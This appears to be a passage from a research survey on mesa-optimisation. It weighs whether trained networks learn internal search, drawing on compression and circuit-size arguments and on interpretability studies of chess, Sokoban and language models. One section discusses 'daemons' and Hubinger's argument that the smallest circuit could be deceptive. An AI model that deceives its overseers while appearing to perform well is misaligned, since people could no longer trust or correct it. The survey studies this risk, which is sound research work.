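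The choice of $x^2$ also implies that the first bit of search takes almost none of the available bits, which is doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that much of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. If search takes an extra 50 bits to get started, then with ten kinds of case the best network that searches gets a total of 7.5, against 10 for one that doesn't. With forty kinds, the network that searches still does better, with 7.1 against 2.5. The model also assumes that training finds the best $x$, which gradient descent may never reach.

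Hubinger and colleagues suggest that tasks involving people may also favour search. People often plan, so a network that predicts what they will do or write may need to reason about planning, and it could reuse the same machinery for its own planning. This could matter for language models, which train on human writing. But a network can also predict many human choices from habits and context, and the argument doesn't show how often it would have to reconstruct the planning behind them.

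### Storing routes or storing a search

The second main argument is about compression. Hubinger and colleagues think training generally favours simple networks, and a search can be a short description of complicated behaviour.

Storing a 50-move route through a maze takes 100 bits if each move goes in one of four directions, since each move takes 2 bits to record. If a program that can search any maze takes 2,000 bits, a table of these routes is larger than the program once it covers more than 20 mazes. A single route of more than 1,000 moves would also be larger than the program. Hubinger and colleagues use a case like this to argue that strong pressure for short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even if training contained only one maze.

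Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give this break-even logic a general form. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, which has two parts. With $N$ examples, the part of the expected length that depends on the model $p$ is

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per example because its predictions are imperfect. A complicated but accurate model becomes worthwhile only when there are enough examples to repay its higher fixed cost.

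By the same formula, search also competes with rules of thumb, as well as with a table. Suppose a rule such as heading towards the exit and following the wall when blocked takes 300 bits and leaves 20 bits of corrections per maze. It beats the table from the fourth maze onwards, and the search program overtakes it only after 85 mazes. If the corrections took 2 bits per maze, the search program would need more than 850 mazes to overtake it.

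Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to sort images of handwritten digits into small and large numbers. Besides the digit's shape, an image could contain a colour that often matched the right answer, or a watermark that was very informative but required the network to memorise many patterns. The theory predicts that networks switch from colour to shape as the data increase and, in a different set-up, from shape to watermarks. The researchers report that the networks did so. This supports the idea of a trade-off between complexity and accuracy, but none of these clues requires search. $L(p)$ also depends on the learner, so a search procedure with a short description in a programming language may have a long one in a network.

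The strength of the pressure depends on how much spare room the network has. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network of limited size has to compress to make the most of its capacity. A network with room for 10 million bits could store the routes for 100,000 of the mazes above. So a larger network can represent more search algorithms but is under less pressure to use them. The extra room doesn't help the lookup table if every training maze is new, because stored routes are then useless. In that case, search competes with rules of thumb that work on unfamiliar mazes.

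Evolution may have been under more pressure to compress than gradient descent is, because it specifies a brain indirectly, through a limited amount of DNA, while gradient descent sets each weight directly. This difference weakens the inference from evolution producing human planning to training producing learned optimisers, although people disagree about how much the limit on DNA mattered.

### Paying for serial steps

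A short program can take a long time to run. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a reply to the compression argument, gives the example of bogosort, a very short program that shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Sorting ten items this way takes 3.6 million shuffles on average. Programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation whose number of steps, arithmetic per step and memory are fixed in advance. A search uses some of these limited resources, which could otherwise be used for a better rule of thumb.

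In the maze example, a stored route takes one lookup, but a breadth-first search that advances one move at a time needs 50 rounds. A program can store the instructions for a round once and reuse them, while a network without loops needs a copy for every round. Suppose that 1,500 of the program's 2,000 bits describe the repeated round. Fifty copies plus the remaining 500 bits come to 75,500 bits, which raises the break-even point with the table from 20 mazes to 755.

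A better algorithm needs fewer rounds. Joining partial routes takes only six, because $2^6=64$ is more than 50. If its instructions for a round are equally short, the network needs 9,500 bits and breaks even at 95 mazes. However, it needs much more working space. For a maze with 100 cells, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a million blank tokens.

A forward pass through a fixed-depth network takes the same time however many of its layers do useful work, so training doesn't reward finishing early. Without slowing the network, search can use layers that would otherwise do little. It is at a disadvantage when it needs more layers than the network has, or when it displaces a more useful computation.

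Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect pressure for short descriptions to favour learned optimisers and pressure for short running times to work against them. They also expect memory that lasts between steps to help. A recurrent network reuses the same weights in every round, so the maze search again needs about 2,000 bits and breaks even at 20 mazes. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can also reuse its weights, though it has to keep track of the search in the text.

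An early version of the paper said that networks with a wide "algorithmic range", such as recurrent networks, were more likely to become learned optimisers. The same reader objected that algorithmic range was an inductive bias and had little to do with capacity, since a tabular learner has a high capacity but a low algorithmic range. An author answered that the two ideas were basically the same and changed the term to "model capacity". The reader had the better argument. On a fixed, finite set of inputs, recurrence may add no new functions to those a large enough ordinary network can compute, but it lets a network represent repeated steps with fewer parameters, which can change which algorithm training finds.

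Engineers can also build a search into the system and train the network only to score the options. Hubinger and colleagues think this reduces the benefit of learning a second search inside the network. The whole system is still an optimiser, but its designers know where the search is and can choose or train its objective more directly.

### Weight norm and program length

The compression argument has more formal support for networks that loop. This support involves weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and often improves generalisation. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) relates the size of a network's weights to the length of the shortest program that computes the same function.

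The theorem applies to a transformer that repeats a single block until it signals that it has finished. Its input gains a blank token after every repetition, so its memory can grow without limit. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number $\delta$ and lies within fixed bounds, although the network computes with exact fractions along the way. If $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, then

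$$\min_{\theta:\,F_\theta=f}\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p}\sim\frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)}.$$

$F_\theta$ is the function the network computes, and $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the sizes of the network's weights, each raised to the power $p$. With $p=2$, this is the sum of squares that weight decay normally reduces. If every nonzero weight has size $\delta$, the left-hand side is the number of nonzero weights. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

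Musat proves this in two directions. He turns a network into a program by listing its nonzero weights and their positions, which takes roughly $\log_2 m$ bits per weight when there are $m$ of them. He turns a program into a network by encoding it in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, then adding weights that read the pattern and run the program. The part that runs the program has a fixed size, and the part that reads the pattern grows with the program's length but more slowly than the number of nonzero weights in the pattern, so neither affects the limit. The logarithm appears in the theorem because a nonzero weight carries information in its position as well as its value.

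For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, but it is accurate only for much longer programs. With the matrix sizes chosen in the proof, storing a million-bit program takes about 375,000 such weights, and the construction doesn't work for programs of 65,536 bits or fewer. The theorem therefore gives no useful figure for a 2,000-bit maze solver, and at that length the choice of programming language also matters.

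These networks can encode a short program with small weights, however long the program runs. Musat shows that, in the limit of very complex tasks, if training found the lowest possible sum of the loss and a suitably scaled weight penalty, it would compress the data almost as well as any program could. Such training would favour search over a large lookup table if searching is by far the shortest way to describe a task's solutions.

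The theorem doesn't cover ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers, because the proof needs a network that can run any program. It also describes only the best possible weights and doesn't show that gradient descent reaches them. It doesn't carry over easily to randomly drawn weights either. Musat proves that as these looped networks grow, if each weight is drawn independently, either almost no networks have small weights or almost all of them never give an output.

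For networks without loops, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot on ResNets, in which each layer adds its output to its input. The result relates the smallest weight norm of a ResNet for a given function to the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates that function. Circuit size differs greatly from program length because a circuit can't loop. It needs separate gates for every step of a search, just as it needs gates for the entries in a table.

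### The smallest circuit

Training that favoured small circuits might not produce optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues offer the "speculative conjecture" that a circuit with the fewest gates, or the least depth, for its problem can't be a learned optimiser. They reason that a circuit could save gates or time by replacing a search with heuristics worked out beforehand.

The conjecture grew out of a question Paul Christiano asked in *Open question*: whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", a system with aims of its own that solves the problem only because this serves those aims. He suspected that it couldn't. If a circuit works out whether it should predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could leave out this reasoning and simply predict well. The smaller circuit would still need any search required to find the answer, so this intuition supports the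 claim about daemons better than the broader conjecture about optimisers.

Neither claim has a proof. Christiano notes that the key terms lack clear definitions. A daemon's parts might also be so scrambled that no efficient method could turn its circuit into a smaller one. That possibility rules out the most obvious kind of proof.

The conjecture seems to have counterexamples unless it is restricted further. One commenter considered the problem of listing every step that a given computer program takes. If the input is a program that plans, even the smallest circuit for this problem has to reproduce its planning. Supporters of the conjecture would need to exclude problems that already contain an optimiser, and the discussion didn't settle how.

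Evan Hubinger later gave a conditional argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive. Suppose the smallest circuit that does well on a set of tasks works by searching for a good policy for each task and then running it, and that for one task this search finds a deceptive policy. The set can be combined into a single task that begins by picking one of the original tasks at random. The requirement on the circuit is unchanged, so the smallest circuit is the same and is still deceptive on that one task. A later comment under Christiano's question called this argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer".

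The argument assumes that the smallest circuit performs search, which the 2019 conjecture denies. Readers also noticed that the proof uses no special property of deception and would work for any other property. The argument's strength depends on whether search is the most compact way to handle a varied set of tasks. Hubinger thinks it is, because a lookup table grows with every task while a learning algorithm doesn't. Critics replied that a collection of good heuristics might be smaller than either.

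For the five-by-five maze, a lookup table with a gate for each possible maze needs about $10^{12}$ gates. A circuit that finds the length of the shortest route by joining partial routes checks $25^3=15{,}625$ combinations in each of five rounds. Each combination takes an addition and a comparison of small numbers, so a few million gates are enough. The lookup table is therefore not the smallest circuit. But this doesn't show that the smallest circuit compares routes, since an even smaller one might use a different method.

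### Heuristics worked out in advance

Beren Millidge argues for such heuristics in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each new situation when it arises, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortised optimiser learns from many examples how to go straight from a situation to a good response. Learning this takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little. For example, suppose that searching a maze takes 10,000 operations, while a learned rule takes 100 operations per maze and 100 million to learn. The rule saves computation overall after about 10,100 mazes.

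Training further favours heuristics over a search procedure inside a network, because the loss depends on what the network can do within its forward pass and not on how much computation training used.

Direct optimisation has advantages too. Millidge notes that a chess search needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortised player would need to see millions of games and may fail on positions unlike them. But planning has struggled where there are very many possible actions, or where the planner can't see everything that matters. Successful systems often combine direct optimisation with amortisation. AlphaGo's search, for example, starts from learned estimates of which moves are promising and how good each position is. People also seem to use both, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid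 that relies mainly on amortisation, but says he is highly uncertain.

Millidge also thinks that a fixed-length forward pass, with no recurrence or branching, makes it quite hard for a powerful optimiser to form inside a network. A critic answered that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that feedforward networks can do many things. The constructions described earlier support part of this answer, because a few layers can perform several gradient steps or a short route search, but they don't show that a powerful general planner would fit. Millidge allows that an optimiser could spread over many forward passes, for instance by storing information in the text a language model writes.

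Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the word only for processes that evaluate many candidates and return the best. By that standard, a network that takes five gradient steps from a well-chosen starting point is hardly searching, although it fits the definition of an optimiser used here. John Wentworth, whom the essay criticises, uses "search" for any general problem-solving method, including those that break a problem into parts and consider very few complete solutions. He replied that such methods rely on general heuristics, which a network could learn once and use on many problems. If he is right, good heuristics could be part of an efficient search as well as a substitute for one.

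*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as solving random mazes. Rules of thumb help little there, so a preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search. The balanced mix of graph problems on which Saparov and colleagues' transformers learned to search is close to this case. When a simple shortcut usually gives the right answer, as it did on some of the graphs that Ye and colleagues used, training may put little pressure on the model to replace it.

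## Search and optimisation found in trained networks

Researchers can also look for search directly inside trained networks. Saparov and colleagues found it in their small transformers, but they had trained these only to find routes through graphs. Others have looked in chess networks, puzzle-playing agents and language models, where the evidence is more mixed.

### What would count as evidence

A high score on a task can't show that a network searches, since the two programs for the nine-cell maze gave identical answers and only one searched. Testing a network on new problems rules out a table of stored answers, but the network could still be using rules of thumb that also work on those problems. Researchers therefore look inside the network for evidence of search.

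Researchers can check whether the network's activations, its internal numbers, contain information about steps it will take later. They train a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict those steps from the activations. A probe can learn part of the task by itself, so they also train one on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the two probes.

A network's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its actions, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the actions change as predicted. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws this distinction for language models that complete rhyming couplets. Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and the model ends the second with "night". A place in the network is "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict "night" there much better than at other positions. It is "causally active" only if swapping in the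 activations from a run with a different rhyme makes the model write that rhyme instead.

Another sign of search is that the same network gives better answers when it runs for more steps, because a program that looks up its answer would not improve with extra time.

Finding a plan that probes can read and interventions can change does not prove that a network searches. Suppose the table program for the maze copies its stored route, 1–4–5–8–9, into working memory before following it. A probe could read the route, and replacing cell 4 with cell 2 would change the first step, yet the program has never compared two routes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and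 selects the best. Evidence of search in this sense has to include the rejected candidates and some sign of how the network scored them. The definition of an optimiser used here is slightly wider and also covers a procedure that improves a single candidate step by step.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine in which a neural network guides a programmed tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the tree search. Given a position, this network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers, about 109 million parameters and one token for each of the 64 squares.

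Nothing in the architecture performs a tree search, but the network was trained to reproduce the results of tree searches that an earlier Leela had run. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same method for a newer Leela network. That network's target for each position is the share of visits that the search gave to each move, with promising moves visited more often. Training therefore rewarded the network for matching the search's results, regardless of how it computed them.

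Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. They kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

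A network that looks ahead needs information about the rook move before it settles on the knight move. A probe could predict the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing those on the third move's target square in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower a 50 per cent probability of the right move to 13 per cent. For the most sensitive square with no special role in the puzzle, the effect was only enough to lower that probability to 37 per cent.

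They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights. Setting only the one that links these two squares to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads each follow the moves of one kind of piece. If the third move is by a rook, for example, the rook heads seem to compute which moves the rook could make from its new square. Blocking that information had an equally large effect in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested.

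This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but only along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues say that they did not test whether it compares several lines, and that they chose unusually complex positions.

### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, but still better than with random weights. The same head in layer 12 also carried information back from later moves, and it responded more to the pattern of squares than to how far ahead the moves were. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism.

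Cruz then looked at positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that the network compares two continuations. Probes could also predict the opponent's moves, but disrupting the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect. A proper tree search in chess depends heavily on the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues had found the same lack of effect and suggested that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

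*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines which internal features affect each candidate move in a newer Leela network. For the two highest-scoring moves, the sets of influential features overlapped by only 7 per cent on average, and by less than 2 per cent when one move scored much higher than the other. The network therefore assesses its candidates largely in parallel. Part of this separation comes from the design, because the output stage computes each move's score from only the squares the piece leaves and reaches. Parallel scoring is also not enough for search, since an image classifier scores "cat" and "dog" in parallel without predicting what would follow from either answer.

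One example shows how far the network is from a reliable tree search. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Removing a white pawn with no apparent connection to the checkmate raised the queen move's probability to 91.7 per cent. A program that searched even one move deep would have found the checkmate with or without that pawn.

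### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such mistakes follow a pattern. They took the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and passed its activations after each layer straight to the output stage to see which move it would choose at that point. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh, and then to 2,268 at the end. Until the last few layers, the network's ranking of the moves had almost nothing in common with its final ranking, so the network doesn't start with a rough answer and steadily refine it.

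Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked in them much as it did in solved puzzles, and a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones, and most of the forgotten solutions involved sacrificing a piece. Changing the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

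These mistakes would not have matched the training target. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. The likely cause of the mistakes is a preference for safety that helps in ordinary games but causes errors in rare positions.

Leela's network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. So the network does not choose moves by picking the one that leads to the position with the highest estimate, as an optimiser with that estimate as its objective would.

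### Grandmaster-level play without a programmed search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play chess without tree search. It had 16 layers and 270 million parameters and was trained on positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. As with Leela, the targets came from a search, but training did not require the network to run one. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of which began from a position in the training data.

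These results rule out memorisation, but they don't show what the network computes internally. The network evaluates one move at a time, so a separate, ordinary program runs it once for each of the 30 or so legal moves and plays the one with the highest score. The complete system therefore compares candidate moves by score, but its designers wrote that comparison into the program.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller model while keeping the parameter count fixed. The 2-layer network solved 54.7 per cent of the puzzles and the 4-layer network solved 40.5 per cent, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80 per cent. They suggest that depth could help a transformer carry out the repeated steps of a search. Depth would also help a network that builds complicated rules of thumb out of simpler ones.

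Their tournament shows how much search outside the network still adds.

| System | Policy network alone | Value network, comparing the next positions | With a tree search of 400 simulated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela with its tree search would take about 96 per cent of the points against its policy network alone, by the usual Elo formula. Even comparing the positions one move ahead beats the policy network in both systems. Search clearly still adds playing strength that the policy networks have not learned.

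Hubinger and colleagues remarked in 2019 that a plain network good at chess would plausibly need to learn its own tree search. The evidence supports this only in part. Networks can play very well in one pass, and the most closely studied one does look ahead. But with 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 27,000 continuations of three moves and about 22 billion of seven, and this network, with 15 layers and 64 tokens, can't go through them one by one. Its lookahead must be highly selective, and nobody has found a tree of positions inside it or a rule that picks the best branch. The network also overlooks checkmates that a very shallow search would find.

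The findings fit the forum essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* better. It compares a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits shaped by years of careful analysis. The essay predicted that chess networks would contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, rather than a clean tree search. It predicted the same for networks that solve mazes, but the route-joining algorithm in Saparov's transformers is evidence against that. The tasks may explain the difference, since a few layers can hold an exact method for finding routes but not one for chess.

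### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues built the DRC, a recurrent agent for Sokoban, to test whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in model of the game. The version Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters and three recurrent layers, which run three times before every move.

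The agent was trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels of a box-pushing puzzle, with a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing, and a small penalty for every step. Nobody programmed a search into the agent or rewarded it for planning. But the setup did help, because the network's layers repeat, its memory has the same grid shape as the level, and the puzzles are hard to solve without looking ahead.

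Taufeeque and colleagues trained several probes on the agent's memory and used each one to edit that memory. The first column of numbers gives the accuracy of the probes' predictions, out of 100. The second gives the share of edits that changed the agent's actions as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score) | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
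| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

All four probes can predict something, but only the first, which predicts box directions, reads information that strongly controls what the agent does. The success rate for editing box directions rises to 82.5 per cent if any of the three alternative directions counts as a success. This looser criterion is used because some pushes would obviously trap the box. The same probe also predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. The agent's plan therefore consists mainly of a route for each box.

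Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, independently found similar plans and confirmed the plans' effect by editing them in 200 specially designed levels. They also watched the plans form and described the process as resembling a parallel bidirectional search, which extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time until they meet.

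Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), traced part of this process to particular weights. Some parts of the memory represent "a box here will move right", and others represent the other directions. The weights between them extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, the network does a simple form of backtracking, in which a negative signal travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, allowing another route to take over.

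### What the agent gains from extra time

The agent plays better if it has to wait before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such "thinking steps" raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points, and Bush and colleagues also found gains on medium and hard levels. During the wait, the plan decoded by the probe becomes longer and more accurate. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

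The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles. The plan was usually worse than average when a cycle began, and its accuracy then improved 60 per cent faster per step than at comparable moments outside cycles. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles, as we would expect if the agent was circling to gain time.

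A table of stored solutions can't explain this behaviour. When the researchers replaced the agent's output stage with simple probes, the recurrent part also solved some levels much larger than any in training, including one of 13 by 17 squares. But in a set of zigzag corridors, the agent solved every level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it waited.

### Does the Sokoban agent meet the strict definition?

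The agent improves a candidate plan step by step, so it is an optimiser in the wider sense used here. It is less clear whether it also meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search through possible plans and an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate of how good each plan is and couldn't find one. The benefit of extra time also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, would examine. They sometimes saw the agent drop one plan for another, but never saw it hold two complete plans at once and compare them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value.

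A failed probe is weak evidence that the agent doesn't evaluate its plans, because the agent might store its evaluation in a form the probe can't detect. The later discovery of backtracking also makes the agent look more like an optimiser, since routes compete in its memory and obstacles eliminate some of them. But a rule such as "extend the route unless it is blocked" can produce good plans without any number that represents how good a plan is. The location of the targets may be the only goal the agent represents. If so, the agent has a learned planning procedure whose objective is hard to separate from its representation of the level, and it is hard to say what the agent would pursue in a different game.

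### Gradient descent in trained transformers

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make an attention layer take a gradient step, and also trained such layers from random weights. Every training sequence came from a newly drawn linear rule, so the network had to infer the rule from the examples in its input. The trained single layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. This transformation helps when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

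In this case training produced a small optimiser, but the set-up allowed few alternatives. The task was only to fit linear rules, and the network consisted only of attention without a softmax. A gradient step is the best that one such layer can do on these data, so any training method that worked well would have produced one. The team's 2023 study of mesa-optimisation used a less direct task, predicting the next item in a sequence. It reported that the first layers bring neighbouring items together and later layers take steps like those of gradient descent. The sequences still came from simple rules that the researchers had chosen.

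In the comments on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, one of the essay's authors said this evidence was not very conclusive and treated it as an initial hypothesis. A reader replied that there was enough evidence of something close to gradient descent, and cited a 2022 experiment by Garg and colleagues in which a 12-layer transformer learned from examples in its input about as well as a small network did after 5,000 steps of gradient descent. The reader also cited Akyürek and colleagues, who could partly read the weights of the hidden linear rule from a transformer's activations, and could do so more accurately in later layers.

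If each layer takes about one gradient step, 12 layers can't take 5,000, so the transformer in the first experiment must have reached its answers another way. That experiment shows only that the two methods perform equally well. The second is more informative because it examines what the network's activations contain during the computation.

Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi raised a more serious objection in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). Ordinary language models are trained to predict text, not specifically on sets of worked examples, yet they too can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Shen and colleagues compared this in-context learning with actual gradient descent on the same examples in LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. In-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of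 the examples and changed the model's predictions in different ways. The hand-built constructions also need weights that are mostly zero, which real language models don't have.

The attention layer described earlier adds up one contribution from each example, so shuffling the examples doesn't change its output, whereas a language model's answer can depend on which example comes last. But Shen and colleagues compared the language model with gradient descent on its own weights, which doesn't rule out that it might be fitting a much smaller model that exists only in its activations, as the attention layer does with $W$. There is strong evidence of learned gradient descent in small transformers trained on regression problems, but so far no comparable evidence for ordinary language models.

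### Planned rhymes within a forward pass

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can represent possible endings for a line of verse before it starts the line. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, and reported it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave the model a first line that ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it ended in "green".

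Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer that learned mainly by predicting text. Nobody built a search into it or trained it to plan verse, so the finding is better evidence about general-purpose networks than the regression experiments are. It meets two of the tests, since the researchers could read the planned word and change the line by changing that word. The model also held two candidate words at once, but the study doesn't show that it scored possible lines and picked the best. It might have chosen "rabbit" simply because that word was more strongly associated with carrots.

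Work from 2026 tested how common such plans are and distinguished two parts of planning. In forward planning, the model represents the final word before writing it. In backward planning, that word influences the words the model writes before it. For example, a model planning to answer "elephant" should first write "an" rather than "a".

*What's the plan?* (2026) requires evidence of both parts and reports implicit planning in a set of 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reached a more limited conclusion for the Qwen-3 family. Activating the features of a different rhyme made the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switch to that rhyme. To test for backward planning, the researchers kept the words that a model had written under this influence and then removed the influence. The models usually returned to the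 original rhyme, in nearly 60 per cent of cases, so the words on the way to the new rhyme had done little to prepare for it. (That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used only couplets that the models had rhymed correctly in the first place.)

The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they used different measures and mostly different models. Their disagreement still matters to the question of search. A model that only represents a target word in advance has a goal for the end of its sentence, but one that also chooses the preceding words to fit that target is closer to planning. Even such a model looks only a few words ahead, and neither paper reports a model comparing alternative continuations.

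### Search in written reasoning

Language models also search in the text they write, which is much easier to observe than search inside the network. A model working through a mathematics problem may try one approach, notice a contradiction, write that it will try another, and continue until an answer passes its checks. The text shows the candidates, the tests and the reasons for each rejection. The search is spread over thousands of forward passes. The model also gives better answers when it has room to write more, much as the Sokoban agent performs better when it waits.

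Developers deliberately encourage this kind of search. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in its 2025 paper on the R1 models, described rewarding a language model for correct final answers to problems with checkable solutions. During training, the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and explore other approaches without being shown how. This behaviour suggests that a general-purpose transformer learned a search procedure. However, the training started with a model that had already learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, including many worked solutions and false starts.

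Written reasoning is an imperfect record of the computation behind it. A model can reach its answer early and write the rest as justification, or use information it never mentions. Researchers can test for this as they do with activations, by editing a step in the text and checking whether the final answer changes accordingly.

When a reasoning model searches by writing out its steps, that is not evidence that it searches within a single forward pass, because each pass may only suggest a plausible next step. But reasoning models might come to do internally some of what they now write out. Sandmann and colleagues point out that their training resembles Leela's. In a reasoning model, the network guides a search through possible chains of thought and is then trained on the successful ones. Leela's policy network learned from the results of searches in much the same way, and it came to represent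 moves several turns ahead within one pass. Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models that search internally would also override their own correct solutions, as Leela's network does.
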